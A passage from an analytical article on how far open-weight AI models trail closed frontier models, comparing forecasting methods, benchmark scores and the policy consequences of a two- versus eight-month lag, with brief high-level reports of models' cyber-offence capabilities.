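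| Z.ai's trend line (scaling01) | 31 December 2026 | 1.9 months too late |
| Trend line for all leading Chinese models (scaling01) | 7 March 2027 | 4 months too late |

By this measure, CAISI's lag gave the best forecast, although adding a lag is the weaker method. This was partly luck, because CAISI's eight-month lag was for V4 Pro, which was not the best open-weight model at the time, and the extra months happened to offset the size of Anthropic's jump.

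The substitute may also overstate K3.1 Pro's performance. K3 lagged less on Artificial Analysis's scales than on Epoch's, and K3.1 Pro could show the same pattern. But Epoch AI scored Fable 5.1, which K3.1 Pro matches on the Progress Index, at 166 on the ECI, so K3.1 Pro would have to score five points lower than Fable 5.1 to miss 161. When scaling01 converted K3's Artificial Analysis score to the ECI scale, the result was only one point too high. K3.1 Pro has therefore probably passed 161, but if Mythos Preview's true score is near the top of its interval, the two models could be about level.

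How soon open-weight models match Mythos Preview on the hacking skills that made it important depends on the test. K3 had completed UK AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten runs by July. But in the data behind Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, was still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index. Policymakers who ask when open-weight models will match a given model therefore have to specify the skill and how reliably the models must perform it.

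Forecasters now face the same problem with Claude Fable 5.2, which Epoch AI scored at 174 in November. Adding K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag to Fable 5.2's release date suggests that an open-weight model will catch up in February 2027. If K3.1 Pro is worth 166 points, it is eight points behind, and at 13.8 points a year an open-weight model would catch up in June. But a score of 166 would mean that Moonshot had gained almost nine points in just over three months, which is much faster than its earlier pace. At that rate, the February date would be about right.

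### Will open-weight models overtake closed ones?

Extending trend lines further can produce a date when the gap disappears or reverses. In July, scaling01 extended the trends for American and Chinese models on two independent indexes. Chinese models would overtake American ones in 2027 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index but would never catch up on the ECI.

The article gives two dates for the crossing on the Artificial Analysis index, late 2027 and early 2027. The earlier date may refer to Moonshot alone, whose line crosses Anthropic's in February 2027. On the ECI, Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year, or 18.1 without Mythos Preview, so even Z.ai was falling further behind.

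One possible explanation is that the Artificial Analysis index has a maximum of 100, so models that already score highly have less room to improve. When scaling01 corrected for this, Moonshot and Z.ai still had faster peak rates of improvement than the American companies. Other explanations include distillation and the emphasis on coding and agentic tasks, which developers can train for. Copying a known advance is also easier than making a new one. And scaling01 looked only at the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, which would make Chinese progress look faster than it was.

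So far, events fit the ECI forecast better. The best public score rose from Fable 5's 160 in June to Fable 5.2's 174 in November. At the average pace since September 2024, that 14-point gain would have taken a year, although Epoch AI cautions that Fable 5.2 is only one data point. The target date of the Artificial Analysis forecast has not yet passed. In October, Willison noted that K3.1 Pro had come closer to the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index than any previous open-weight model, but it was no longer near parity after the index's next revision.

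#### The zero gap of 3 December 2026

One forecast has already failed. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to open-weight models' lag behind the frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026.

By Raschka's count, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on the related Progress Index that day. Ergo, a new flagship whose weights Amazon had released two days earlier, was 177 days behind.

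Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not take the date seriously and repeated the calculation with 18 separate benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. The average lag across these benchmarks stayed flat at just under five months. Most of the apparent progress came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. The lag on most other tests had grown slightly.

The actual lag in December was between his two results. An analyst who used only the headline index would have predicted parity, even though every score in it came from an independent tester.

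A straight line is also a poor model of a lag because it continues below zero, which would mean that open-weight models lead by more each month. The data up to June could not support that.

### Catch-up times in three eras

Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own tests, instead of using a single trend line. For each era, they measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began it.

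| Era | First closed model | Open-weight model that caught up | Time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 |

The first figure is measured from March 2023, when OpenAI gave developers access to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. Another halving would bring it to about 2.4 months.

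Inflated self-reported scores can't explain this pattern, because SemiAnalysis ran most of the tests itself and took the other results from Artificial Analysis and Datacurve, which also run benchmarks. It ran the open-weight models with the software, hardware and settings that were in use when each model came out. Each model's overall score is the average of four tests, with the best result in the era set to 100.

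But the halving depends on which models mark the start of each era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because experts regard it as the first reliable agent. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days later and scored higher on SemiAnalysis's own tests. Open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so using it as the starting point would make the latest drop about 30% instead of almost half. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also an odd starting point, since OpenAI announced the stronger GPT-4 in the same month.

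Part of the first drop came from a smaller starting gap. Llama 2, the first open-weight model to approach the frontier, was 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, while DeepSeek R1 started 12.1 points behind in the second era. Three eras allow only two comparisons, which are too few to establish a trend.

The explanation for why the gap moves in cycles is more useful for policy. A closed developer pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out how it was done and close the gap. If this is right, the lag will look shortest just before the next advance, when governments are most likely to conclude that the lead has gone. The summer of 2026 fits this pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra within about two months of Axios's report, and both models score at least eight ECI points above K3.

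### Models that are not public

All these lags are measured from the date a closed model became public, but its developer had it earlier. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, although scaling01 notes that this version may not have been the final one.

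The choice of starting date can change the lag by more than three months. If Fable 5, Mythos Preview and the February version are all about equally capable, the time until open-weight models reached their level on 4 November is:

| Counted from | Date | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's public release | 9 June 2026 | 4.9 |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 6.9 |
| First use by Anthropic's employees | 24 February 2026 | 8.3 |

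Defenders should count from the date they got access. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with selected organisations in April through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Everyone else got access in June. A government comparing the research abilities of American and Chinese developers would need the February date and the date Moonshot first had K3.1 Pro working internally. Moonshot's date is not public, so 8.3 months probably overstates how far its researchers were behind Anthropic's.

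News coverage of K3 mostly left this out. RANE's *Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026) was an exception, limiting the comparison to publicly released models and noting that the rankings excluded Mythos. In July, scaling01 argued that K3 seemed to have caught up mainly because American companies were holding back their strongest models, given the uncertain legal position of models with dangerous capabilities. The scores of the models released that autumn support this argument but don't show why the companies waited.

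Longer safety testing could also shrink the public lag. If American companies spent three more months testing each model before release, open-weight models would appear to catch up three months sooner without having improved. Axios warned that tougher safety rules could slow American companies just as China accelerates. A government that introduced such rules and watched only the public lag might wrongly conclude that its companies were losing their technical lead.

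Cloutier and colleagues doubt that safety testing explains the shorter catch-up times. They estimate a delay of about 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and Fable 5's release, roughly half the delay for GPT-4.

### Two months or eight?

Whether open-weight models lag by two months or eight matters most for work that takes about that long. According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that the best models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, open-weight models two months behind the best closed models can complete tasks about 70% as long, and those eight months behind can complete tasks a quarter as long.

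If the lag were two months, a company using a closed model to find weaknesses in its products would have to concentrate on flaws it can fix with a software update. If the lag were eight months, it could also redesign a vulnerable component or replace equipment that no longer receives updates. The company should plan around the early end of a forecast's range, because finishing late usually does more harm than finishing early. For Mythos Preview's general capability, the early end of the range from Z.ai's trend line was 24 October, which would have been a safer deadline than the central estimate of 31 December.

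The lag also affects the value of reviewing models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed that developers share frontier models with a standards body for up to 30 days before release, according to Clark. A 30-day delay would use half of a two-month public lead but only an eighth of an eight-month one. Governments that want to protect the lead would find the review much easier to accept if CAISI's eight-month figure is right.

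Decisions about a particular open-weight model depend much less on the lag. A developer or regulator deciding whether it is safe to publish a model's weights needs to know what that model can do, which a direct test will show better than the model's distance from a closed rival. Publishing weights is irreversible whether the lag is two months or eight, and legislation that takes two years to pass will arrive too late for the current generation of models at either lag.

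The case for restricting Chinese models in Western markets also depends only loosely on the lag. Axios reported that K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8 and that customers could adapt it and run it on their own systems. Many would choose it for those reasons even if it were eight months behind. Axios expects restrictions to protect American companies at home while giving up users abroad, and a more accurate estimate of the lag would do little to resolve that trade-off.

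Some defensive work is urgent however far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, because they can already exploit some security flaws. Software developers often publish a security fix before it reaches every user, and attackers can study the fix to learn how to exploit the flaw. In offline experiments that Epoch AI reported in November, GLM-5.3 used this method to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser, without human help and for about $1,000 each. It failed with Chrome, though Epoch thinks better prompts or a stronger model might succeed. Browser makers can start reducing this risk now, without waiting for a forecast, by delivering fixes to users faster.
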